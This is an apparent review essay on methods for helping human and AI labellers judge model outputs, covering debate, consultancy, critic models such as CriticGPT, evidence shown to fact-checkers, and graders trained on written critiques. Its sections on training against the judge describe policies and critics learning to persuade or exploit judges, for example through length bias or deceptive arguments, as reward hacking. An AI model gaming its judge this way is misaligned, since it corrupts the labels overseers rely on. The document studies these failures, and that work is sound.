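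Labellers often have opinions about medicine or politics, but rarely about a science-fiction story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted either as a consultant or as two debaters. They could ask questions in both set-ups. Each set-up had 448 sessions, which took about 11 minutes on average.

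*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 either argued for one of two statements about a subject, in a consultancy, or played two debaters who each argued for one. Only the people in consultancies could ask questions, while the others read a finished debate.

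| Study and set-up | Could people ask questions? | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | Yes | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | Yes | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | No | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | Yes | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after questioning one consultant. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate improved by 16 points without asking any questions. However, they started out less accurate than the consultancy group, and with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, the difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

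Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. About as many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one (22.5%) as from wrong to right (20%). After a debate, 20.7% switched to the right answer and only 4.3% switched away from it. A developer who took rising confidence as a sign of better labels would wrongly conclude that consultancy improves them.

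Rahman and colleagues also found that only 49% of people kept a correct judgement after a consultant argued against it. Among people with mainstream views, meaning those closer to the scientific consensus, the figure was 40%. Sceptics became more accurate with either set-up, so consultancy mainly harmed the mainstream group.

Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% where it was wrong. If labellers responded the same way to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, about 8% of the answers they approved would be wrong, compared with 10% of all its answers, but they would also reject about 16% of its right answers. Labellers who knew the chatbot was usually right might trust it more, and so approve more of both its right and wrong answers.

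Even the successful debates were slow. A true-or-false label carries at most about 0.05 bits when it is right 63.2% of the time, as before the debates, and about 0.12 bits when it is right 70.1% of the time, as after them. One label given after a debate therefore carries as much information as a little over two given before. If a person can judge a claim alone in less than about four and a half minutes, a developer could get more information from the 11 minutes a debate takes by asking more people instead. If most people share the same misconception, though, a debate could be the better use of time.

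### When the judge is an AI system

AI judges could save labellers' time, but the evidence that they benefit from debate is mixed. Carro and colleagues had several language models judge debates without assigning them any opinions beforehand. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Many of these models probably knew the relevant facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human participants did.

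In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested more directly whether debate produces better reward labels. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong, and the researchers compared the label with the known result. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. This was a fairer test than ordinary consultancy because the model did not have to argue for an answer it considered wrong.

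Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The score counts performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. With debate, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which is especially valuable in training because each mistaken approval rewards the policy for an error.

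In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution. The judges also often stopped checking for themselves. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It often summarised the critic's assessment instead of testing it. A human labeller may also be tempted to accept an expert critic's assessment without checking it.

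Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues left the judge's questions out of the main experiment because they had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs. If the first objection matters most, labellers may do just as well with a critique they didn't ask for, or with a one-turn debate like those researchers have shown to fact-checkers.

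### What happens when a policy trains against the judge

A developer can use the result of a questioning session as training data in two ways. The simpler way is to use the verdict as an ordinary label on the original answer, and the other is to reward the experts for persuading the judge. Michael and colleagues propose training an AI judge on people's judgements of debates, then having a model debate copies of itself and rewarding each copy according to the probability the judge assigns to its answer. People would keep judging new debates so that the AI judge keeps up with the debaters.

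Both methods give the model an incentive to persuade the judge, even when its answer is wrong. If judges agreed at the same rates as in the study by Rahman and colleagues, 84% for right answers and 63% for wrong ones, a policy that earned a reward of 1 for each agreement would gain 0.21 on average by switching from wrong answers to right ones. It could gain up to 0.37 by keeping its wrong answers and learning to persuade the judge every time. The outcome of training depends on which is easier to learn.

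Khan and colleagues tested this pressure without training a model. They had each expert write up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. As this selection made consultants more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate. It helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers but left their deceptive arguments weak, with more room to improve.

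More persuasive debaters had the opposite effect, making judges more accurate. In a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters, those assigned the right answer had an advantage that grew with skill. A debater who was better at defending a wrong answer also faced an opponent who was better at exposing its flaws. Human judges were also less accurate when Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with weaker models. This contrast is the best argument for adding an opponent whenever a labeller questions the policy. A method that works with today's policy may stop working after the policy has trained against it, which seems much more likely when the labeller hears from only one side.

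A training experiment confirms part of this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace people's. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight votes that accepted it. In the debate version, a copy of the model also wrote a critique and received the remaining share as its reward. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

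Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak is more useful than the small two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

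An opponent can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful objection. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the normal result of training with debate without such a restriction. The experiment had no human judges, and the AI judge could not ask questions.

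### Asking better questions

Poor questions may be another reason questioning adds so little. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) calculated how informative people's questions were in a version of the game Battleship that let players ask anything about the hidden ships. People asked varied and sensible questions, but rarely the most informative ones. When they chose between questions that other people had written, however, they strongly preferred the most informative.

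This suggests giving labellers a list of questions to choose from. For the medicine answers, the list might include "Who should not take these together?" and "Which official source says so?" Earlier labellers or a separate model could write the list, but the policy being judged should not, because it could leave out the question that would expose its mistake.

Nobody in Battleship gives false answers, so a question that works there may fail against a model that has learned to persuade. "Is this safe for everyone?" is a good question for an honest expert, but a misleading one can just say yes. Asking for a source is better because the labeller can look it up. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when experts could argue but not quote, and more accurate when experts could only quote. In the pilot survey, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on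 quotations. The researchers note that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds a theory around checks of this kind. However fluent the explanation, a person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can get through. If a false claim passes each check 30% of the time and the checks are independent, it passes three in a row less than 3% of the time.

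However, the model's replies can influence what the person asks next. A reply about kidneys might lead the student to ask about dosage, where the answer is correct, and never return to the doubtful point. If the model can steer the conversation towards checks that its false claim passes 90% of the time, the claim will pass all three checks about 73% of the time. The limit on errors therefore has to hold whatever conversation came before the check. The theory also allows for people who carry out a check incorrectly, as a student reading a medical leaflet might well do.

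The UK's AI Security Institute lists as an open question whether raters judge better when they can query a strong model. Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without questions, but nobody in these studies made the same comparison for people judging a single model's answer, which is much closer to ordinary labelling. A sandwiching experiment could do so by giving two groups of labellers the same answer, sources and total time, and letting only one group ask the model questions. A developer would then have to repeat the test after training the policy on each group's labels, because a policy trained against the labellers' questions may have learned to answer them convincingly.

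## Critiques and evidence shown to the labeller

If a critic's opening statement does most of the work in a debate, labellers may not need a conversation at all. In assisted labelling, a second model examines the answer first and the labeller reads its report:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. An assistant model, which may be a copy of the policy, looks for flaws in the answer or searches the web for evidence about its claims.
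3. The labeller reads the answer and the report, then gives an ordinary label, such as a choice between two answers or a verdict of accurate or inaccurate.
4. The developer trains on the label. The report has done its work by then, though some methods also train on critiques themselves.

For the medicine question, the assistant might point out that answer A has no warning about weak kidneys, and quote the leaflet for medicine Q. The student could then choose answer B for a sound medical reason. If the assistant had invented the danger, the student would choose B for a false reason and be more confident in the choice.

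### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could copy any of them into their list with a click.

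Labellers who were shown critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some of these could have been bad suggestions that the labellers accepted, so the researchers also used summaries in which a person had deliberately planted a flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who wrote those summaries considered 71% of the aided criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided ones, so most of the extra flaws were real. The help took little time to use. In an early trial, labellers made nearly 13 criticisms an hour with help and about 7 without it.

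The results were weaker for pairwise comparisons. Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques made a single labeller more accurate, taking the combined view of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people improved accuracy. With critiques written by the model, comparisons became faster, but the improvement in accuracy was small and could have been due to chance. A list of flaws in each answer may not help much if the labeller still has to decide which flaws matter more.

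The model also detected flaws that it did not explain, and a labeller can only check the flaws that the critic writes down. The model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a summary was flawed picked out misleading summaries better than a score based on its written critiques, and this kind of gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. The training required code with known mistakes, so contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

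Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, mainly because they wrote fewer comments.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

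A critic that lists more problems will find more real ones and invent more too. McAleese and colleagues adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques. The best setting depends on how well labellers can recognise an invented flaw. Suppose a third of all answers have a serious flaw, and labellers reject an answer only if they believe the critic's complaint. A cautious critic reports 60% of the real flaws and invents a flaw in 5% of the sound answers. An eager critic reports 90% and invents a flaw in 40%. If labellers believe every complaint, 83% of their labels will be right with the cautious critic and 70% with the eager one. If they can dismiss three-quarters of the invented flaws, the figures become 86% and 90%, so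 the student and the nurse might need different critics.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of them not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer lowered the rating substantially. Second labellers who checked "flawless" answers without critiques disagreed that strongly only 6% of the time. Part of the gap could come from selection, because the reviewers saw only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed false critiques.

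Nobody trained a policy on the improved labels. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would produce a better policy, but warn that a critic's consistent biases could make the training data worse. The closest test is the debate training by Kenton and colleagues. Critiques delayed over-optimisation there, but an AI judge read them rather than a human labeller.

### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

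A report can contain raw evidence, an argument, a verdict, or all of these. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts help, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

Their assistant, also built on Gemini, breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. The assistant's confidence is the share of usable runs that agree with that verdict, so it ranges from 50% to 100%.

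The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of unaided raters, recruited online without regard to fact-checking skill, was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Routing only these sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people rating 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

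They then divided new sessions among ten conditions, with about 72 raters in each. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and another saw two complete reports arguing for opposite verdicts, which amounts to a one-turn debate. These are the results for five of the conditions on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
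|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations, which the researchers call evidence, were the only help that significantly improved accuracy. The gain was between four and six points, depending on which of the study's two figures for unaided accuracy is correct. The main chart gives 69.3% and the appendix gives 67.3%. The appendix figure fits the breakdown in the table better.

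Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they over-relied on it and did worse than people with no help. Their overall score implies that they were right only about 45% of the time in those cases. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning had a similar, smaller effect. The interface warned raters in several places that the information could mislead them, but the warnings were not enough to prevent over-reliance.

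Routing makes over-reliance more damaging because it sends people the cases the AI most often gets wrong. If the rates above held for other sentences, showing the AI's verdict would work better than showing evidence alone only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On those sentences, the AI's verdict would be at least about as accurate as the rater's, so the developer could skip the rater.

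Raters were least accurate when shown the opposing reports, though not significantly less accurate than with no help. They may have ignored the reports because there was twice as much text as in any other condition. The assistant had also not learned to argue for both sides. This result is weak evidence against debate in general, because other studies, including that of Khan and colleagues, gave debaters several rounds and used judges who could not look things up.

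Every kind of help made raters slower. Aided ratings that are right 73.3% of the time carry about 0.16 bits each, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 for unaided ones. If raters' mistakes are independent, evidence is therefore worthwhile provided each rating takes less than about one and a half times as long.

### When raters improve with practice

Jain and colleagues reran the evidence condition with 264 people so they could combine several aided ratings per sentence. Majority votes were right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the low-confidence sentences went to unaided people.

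The comparison is not entirely fair to the unaided raters, whose ratings came from the first wave. The new session was open to people who had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to its higher score.

In a later wave, unaided individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, which showed how much practice could matter. Routing to unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy overall, and evidence raised this only to 90.5%. Showing raters the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for raters working alone.

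A labelling procedure that passes a trial can therefore become useless or harmful even if the software stays the same, because the raters learn. Over a long project, the assistant and the policy will change too. A developer who tested evidence once and built it into the interface would still be slowing down the ratings after the benefit had gone.

The developer could notice this by giving a random share of the work to unaided raters and including sentences with known answers. Detecting a small loss takes many ratings. An 80% chance of catching a fall from 74.1% to 70.0% would require about 1,900 ratings with help and another 1,900 without. At the later wave's pace of 13 ratings an hour, the unaided ratings alone would take about 145 hours. Checking every few months may be realistic, but checking every week probably isn't.

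### Routing and advice on other tasks

Routing suits fact-checking because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well. A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science exams, long stories and attempts at deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and routing raised this to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably.

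Even perfect routing could have added little, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, where a developer would most want human judgement, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it could not show which questions to send to humans.

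Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people did no worse than they had without help, unlike in the fact-checking study.

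Advice can still be useful overall when the assistant is much better than the person. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI recommendations for people reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. Unaided people did worse than the AI on every legal requirement. People who saw its recommendations caught most of the wrong ones but accepted some, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad.

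### Breaking answers into claims

An assistant can also make two answers easier to compare without offering an opinion on either. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 splits every sentence of both answers into short claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface prints less relevant claims in paler grey.
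3. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, with a keyword on each line.
4. The labeller explores the claims, opens or closes the full text at will, and chooses the better answer.

In the medicine example, a line would connect the two claims that Q is safe at the normal dose. The claim about weak kidneys would have no matching claim in answer A, so the student would notice the omission at once. The interface would not tell the student whether the warning was true. Shi (2026) notes in a later overview of labelling interfaces that the label is still a plain choice. Developers can therefore use it in existing training without changes.

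Shi and colleagues had 160 people make five comparisons with DxHF and five with ordinary text. The participants' choices matched the labels in a public preference dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded choices made with complete certainty. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

DxHF looks like a good use of time. A choice that is right 66.3% of the time carries about twice as much information as one that is right 61.6% of the time, so DxHF yields more information per second if an ordinary comparison takes more than 18 seconds. That is very likely when each answer has at least five sentences. However, the study used only ten pairs, and its "right" answers were themselves ordinary human preferences, so DxHF may bring people closer to the common opinion without making them better judges of the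 truth.

A smaller study with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the connecting lines and about 63% without the shading. The differences are only suggestive with so few people, but they raise a concern about the shading, because a model decides which claims look important. If the model printed the kidney warning in pale grey, the student might skip it. Shi and colleagues keep the original text available for this reason. They also consider the method unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that it could stop people reading an answer as a whole.

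Splitting up a whole task is riskier than splitting up a text. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each question into smaller ones and send people the ones it was unsure about. On the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, this raised accuracy by 25 points for long stories and by 10 points for factual searches, but it didn't improve accuracy at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model wrote sub-questions about gardening and none about the AI's behaviour.

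### Judging first and revising afterwards

Labellers might be less inclined to follow an assistant if they had to form a view before seeing its report. In this procedure, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, a person gives an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026).

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree by which of them was right. If the person was right, changing their answer is over-reliance and keeping it is correct. If the AI was right, changing the person's answer is correct and keeping it is a failure to use good advice. Cases in which they agree from the start give no information about reliance.

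Some researchers measure only how often people switch to the AI's answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". The same switch fraction can raise or lower the accuracy of the labels. Suppose a labeller is right 70% of the time on true-or-false questions, makes mistakes independently of the AI's, and switches in half of all disagreements. If the AI is right 80% of the time, switching corrects 12% of the labels and makes 7% wrong, so accuracy rises by five points. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, as on the low-confidence sentences, switching corrects 9% and makes 14% wrong, so accuracy falls by five points. A developer needs some questions with known answers to tell these situations apart.

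*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested whether such procedures reduce over-reliance. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to do something first, such as make their own decision or wait.

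When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time. The extra step reduced this to 48%. The share who identified the right ingredient in those cases rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% that people achieved without AI.

Overall accuracy was 57% with the extra step and 56% without it. People must therefore have lost about five points on the questions where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The extra step might still suit a developer who sends difficult cases to people, because the AI is wrong more often in those cases. Nobody has tested the procedure on the fact-checking task, so it is unclear whether it would make verdicts safe to show.

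In a labelling project that runs for months, judging first also lets the developer see whether labellers are improving and whether the assistant still helps them. Each first answer is an unaided label, so the developer doesn't need to pay a separate group to work without the assistant. However, every labeller has to judge each item twice, and the final answers, like labels given after a group discussion, are not independent votes.

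### Effort, pay and attitudes to AI

Jain and colleagues tested whether paying for accuracy would help by doubling the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time. On sentences that the AI had got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning were still misled.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also found no benefit from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of labellers. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures and were told that an AI had taken them from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the mistakes.

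Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, which suggests that the extra work discouraged them from objecting. They let more mistakes through, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A second analysis that controlled for participants' backgrounds found no difference in accuracy. Asking for a correction therefore changes the kind of mistake people make more than the number. If missed errors matter most, for example because approving a wrong answer rewards the policy, a developer could require equal effort for both choices, such as by asking for a short reason whether the labeller accepts or rejects an answer.

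Labellers' attitudes to AI mattered more than their pay. Those who had said in an earlier survey that they were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But attitude did not make up for missing knowledge. Labellers corrected 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

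Recruiting only sceptics could distort labels on questions of taste or values, where their opinions may differ from other people's. A developer could instead mix a few deliberately wrong reports in with the real ones and measure how often each labeller accepts them.

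## Turning written criticism into a reward model

When asked what is wrong with answer A, the nurse might write: "This calls Q safe at the normal dose, but somebody with weak kidneys could end up in hospital. It has to warn them." Here the critique itself is the training material, whereas in assisted labelling it is no longer needed once the labeller has chosen an answer. But the nurse's critique covers a single output, and a training run needs scores for many thousands, most of which the nurse will never read.

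To close this gap, developers replace the reward model with a grader, a language model that reads an output and scores it, usually after writing its own critique. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a written criticism they keep, from the whole text down to a single number. It also covers methods that train the policy on corrected outputs without a reward model.

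### Three ways to teach a grader

- The developer distils the criticism into a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring. A language model reads a batch of outputs with the labeller's critiques, works out what the labeller tends to reward and penalise, and writes criteria with points attached. The rubric then goes into the grader's prompt every time it scores an output.
- The developer puts graded examples in the grader's prompt. Each consists of an output followed by the labeller's whole critique and score, and the grader has to infer the labeller's standards from them.
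- The developer fine-tunes the grader. This takes thousands of outputs with critiques and scores. Training adjusts the grader's weights until it reproduces the critique and then the score, so that it will assess new outputs in the same way.

A rubric or a set of examples needs only a handful of critiques, and the labeller can read a rubric and object to it. Fine-tuning can change a grader's judgement more deeply, but nobody can read what the grader has learned.

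### Train, stop, ask again

Ye and Benton (2026) tested all three in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They were interested in work that experts can judge well but don't have time to judge often. Their experiments used a stronger language model instead of human experts to write long critiques and give scores out of 100.

In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The grader was always a copy of the model in training, so it was much weaker than the expert. Training went in a loop:

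1. The policy trains against the grader's scores.
2. Every 50 steps, the expert scores about 100 new outputs. If its scores have fallen by more than one standard deviation, the policy is over-optimising and training stops.
3. The expert criticises fresh outputs from the current policy.
4. The researchers update the grader with this feedback, and training resumes.

Stopping promptly matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. Fine-tuned graders were more robust, so they skipped the check for those graders and collected new feedback at fixed intervals.

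To measure the possible gain, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 samples. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered and how many fewer expert samples it needed than direct training.

| How the grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
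|---|---|---|
| From the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric, rewritten during training | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Graded examples, a separate set for each topic or proposal | About 35%, some 5,000 samples in all | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques, smaller batches | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques, larger batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

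Fine-tuning clearly worked best. For research plans, the grader did no better with the rubric than without it. Using the same five graded examples for all topics helped little on either task, because the policy soon learned to exploit the grader.

Ye and Benton updated the rubric over four rounds for stories and three for research plans, but nearly all the benefit came in the first. In later rounds of story training, the grader gave almost every story close to its top score, even with a newly written rubric. They interpret this to mean that once a policy has trained against a grader, changing the grader's prompt can no longer do much to correct its judgement.

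Writing the rubrics took very little of the expert's effort, because a language model wrote each one from ten graded outputs. But for stories, the researchers produced 20 candidate rubrics at a time and needed expert scores for 800 stories to find the three that agreed with the expert best. A human expert following this procedure would spend most of the time giving scores rather than writing criticism.

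Choosing which outputs to criticise did not help either. Ye and Benton tried outputs on which the grader's own scores varied most, and outputs on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method produced a better grader than picking at random. Two rubrics written from the same outputs differed more than the selection methods did. These results are compatible with the large savings that Asghari and colleagues reported from well-chosen comparisons, because they selected pairs throughout training, whereas Ye and Benton chose only a few examples for a prompt, from a pool of about 100.

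Fine-tuning needs many critiques before it helps. For stories, training on a small number made the grader agree less with the expert, and agreement improved only with more data. The smallest version that worked began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. Its twentyfold saving still implies about 7,500 critiques in total. If a person needed ten minutes to read and criticise each story, that would take 1,250 hours.

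The fresh feedback was worth collecting. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the beginning, the policy recovered the whole gain with a grader from the second or third round, but not with one trained only on the untrained policy's stories. Christiano and colleagues had found the same problem in Pong.

These results come from one or two runs per method, and runs that differed only in their random starting point sometimes gave noticeably different results. A bigger limitation is that the expert was a stand-in, Claude Opus, which can write thousands of detailed critiques without getting tired or changing its standards the way Shankar and colleagues observed people doing, though its scores did vary by four or five points when it regraded the same story.

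### Full critiques against bare scores

A critique takes much longer to write than a score, so the developer needs to know whether the words add anything. Ye and Benton trained another story grader on scores alone, using as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. The policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the grader back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement then collapsed. The same amount of data with full critiques recovered the whole gain.

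The researchers also tried leaving out the expert's score. The grader read the expert's written feedback on a story and produced its own assessment. The researchers then fine-tuned the grader on these assessments, after removing any that mentioned the feedback. This worked as well as including the expert's score. If the same is true of human experts, they could write feedback and let the grader assign the scores.

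However, the two graders differed in more than their training data. The one trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the one trained on scores gave a number immediately. The score-trained grader may have done worse partly because it couldn't reason first. A fairer test would have both graders write critiques but train only one of them on expert critiques.

### Graders trained on people's critiques

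In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba ran a test of that kind using criticism written by people. Their graders write a critique of two answers and then choose one. Developers usually reward such a grader for choosing the same answer as the labeller, but with only two options it can easily be right for a bad reason. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the grader praised the winning answer's structure, while the human critic had chosen that answer because the other contained historical errors.

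When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique missed the human critic's main points 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these critiques may have made different but valid points. The researchers also checked their measure against only 49 hand-labelled cases.

Their remedy pays the grader for its reasons as well as its choice:

- A critique in an unreadable format earns -1.
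- A wrong choice earns 0, however good the critique.
- A right choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the main points match the human critique.

Most of the 164,000 training pairs had no human critique, so a second network learned to predict the bonus for those pairs. It needed continual updates because its accuracy fell as the grader's writing changed. Adding the bonus only where a human critique existed was worse than ignoring critiques.

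Across seven benchmarks, the grader averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The study reports 64.8% with the bonus, but its individual scores average 63.4%.) The effect on trained policies was larger. When AI judges compared answers from two policies, the one trained with the critique-taught grader won 52% of the time and lost 39%.

A second team, at Tsinghua University and Tencent, found less benefit from this method and more from rubrics. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each human critique into a list of key points. A smaller model learned to write such lists for new pairs, and another learned to check whether the grader's critique covered each point. The grader's critique then receives a score:

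critique score = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × misstated)

Suppose the list for the two medicine answers has three points. If the grader explains the kidney warning correctly, omits the advice to ask a pharmacist and gets the dose wrong, its critique scores 0.4. As in the Alibaba method, the score counts only if the grader also chooses the right answer. When every attempt at a pair is wrong, the grader receives the points it missed and tries again.

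The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for graders built from two different models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Fine-tuning to copy the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for the right choice only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Bonus for matching human critiques, as in the Alibaba method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

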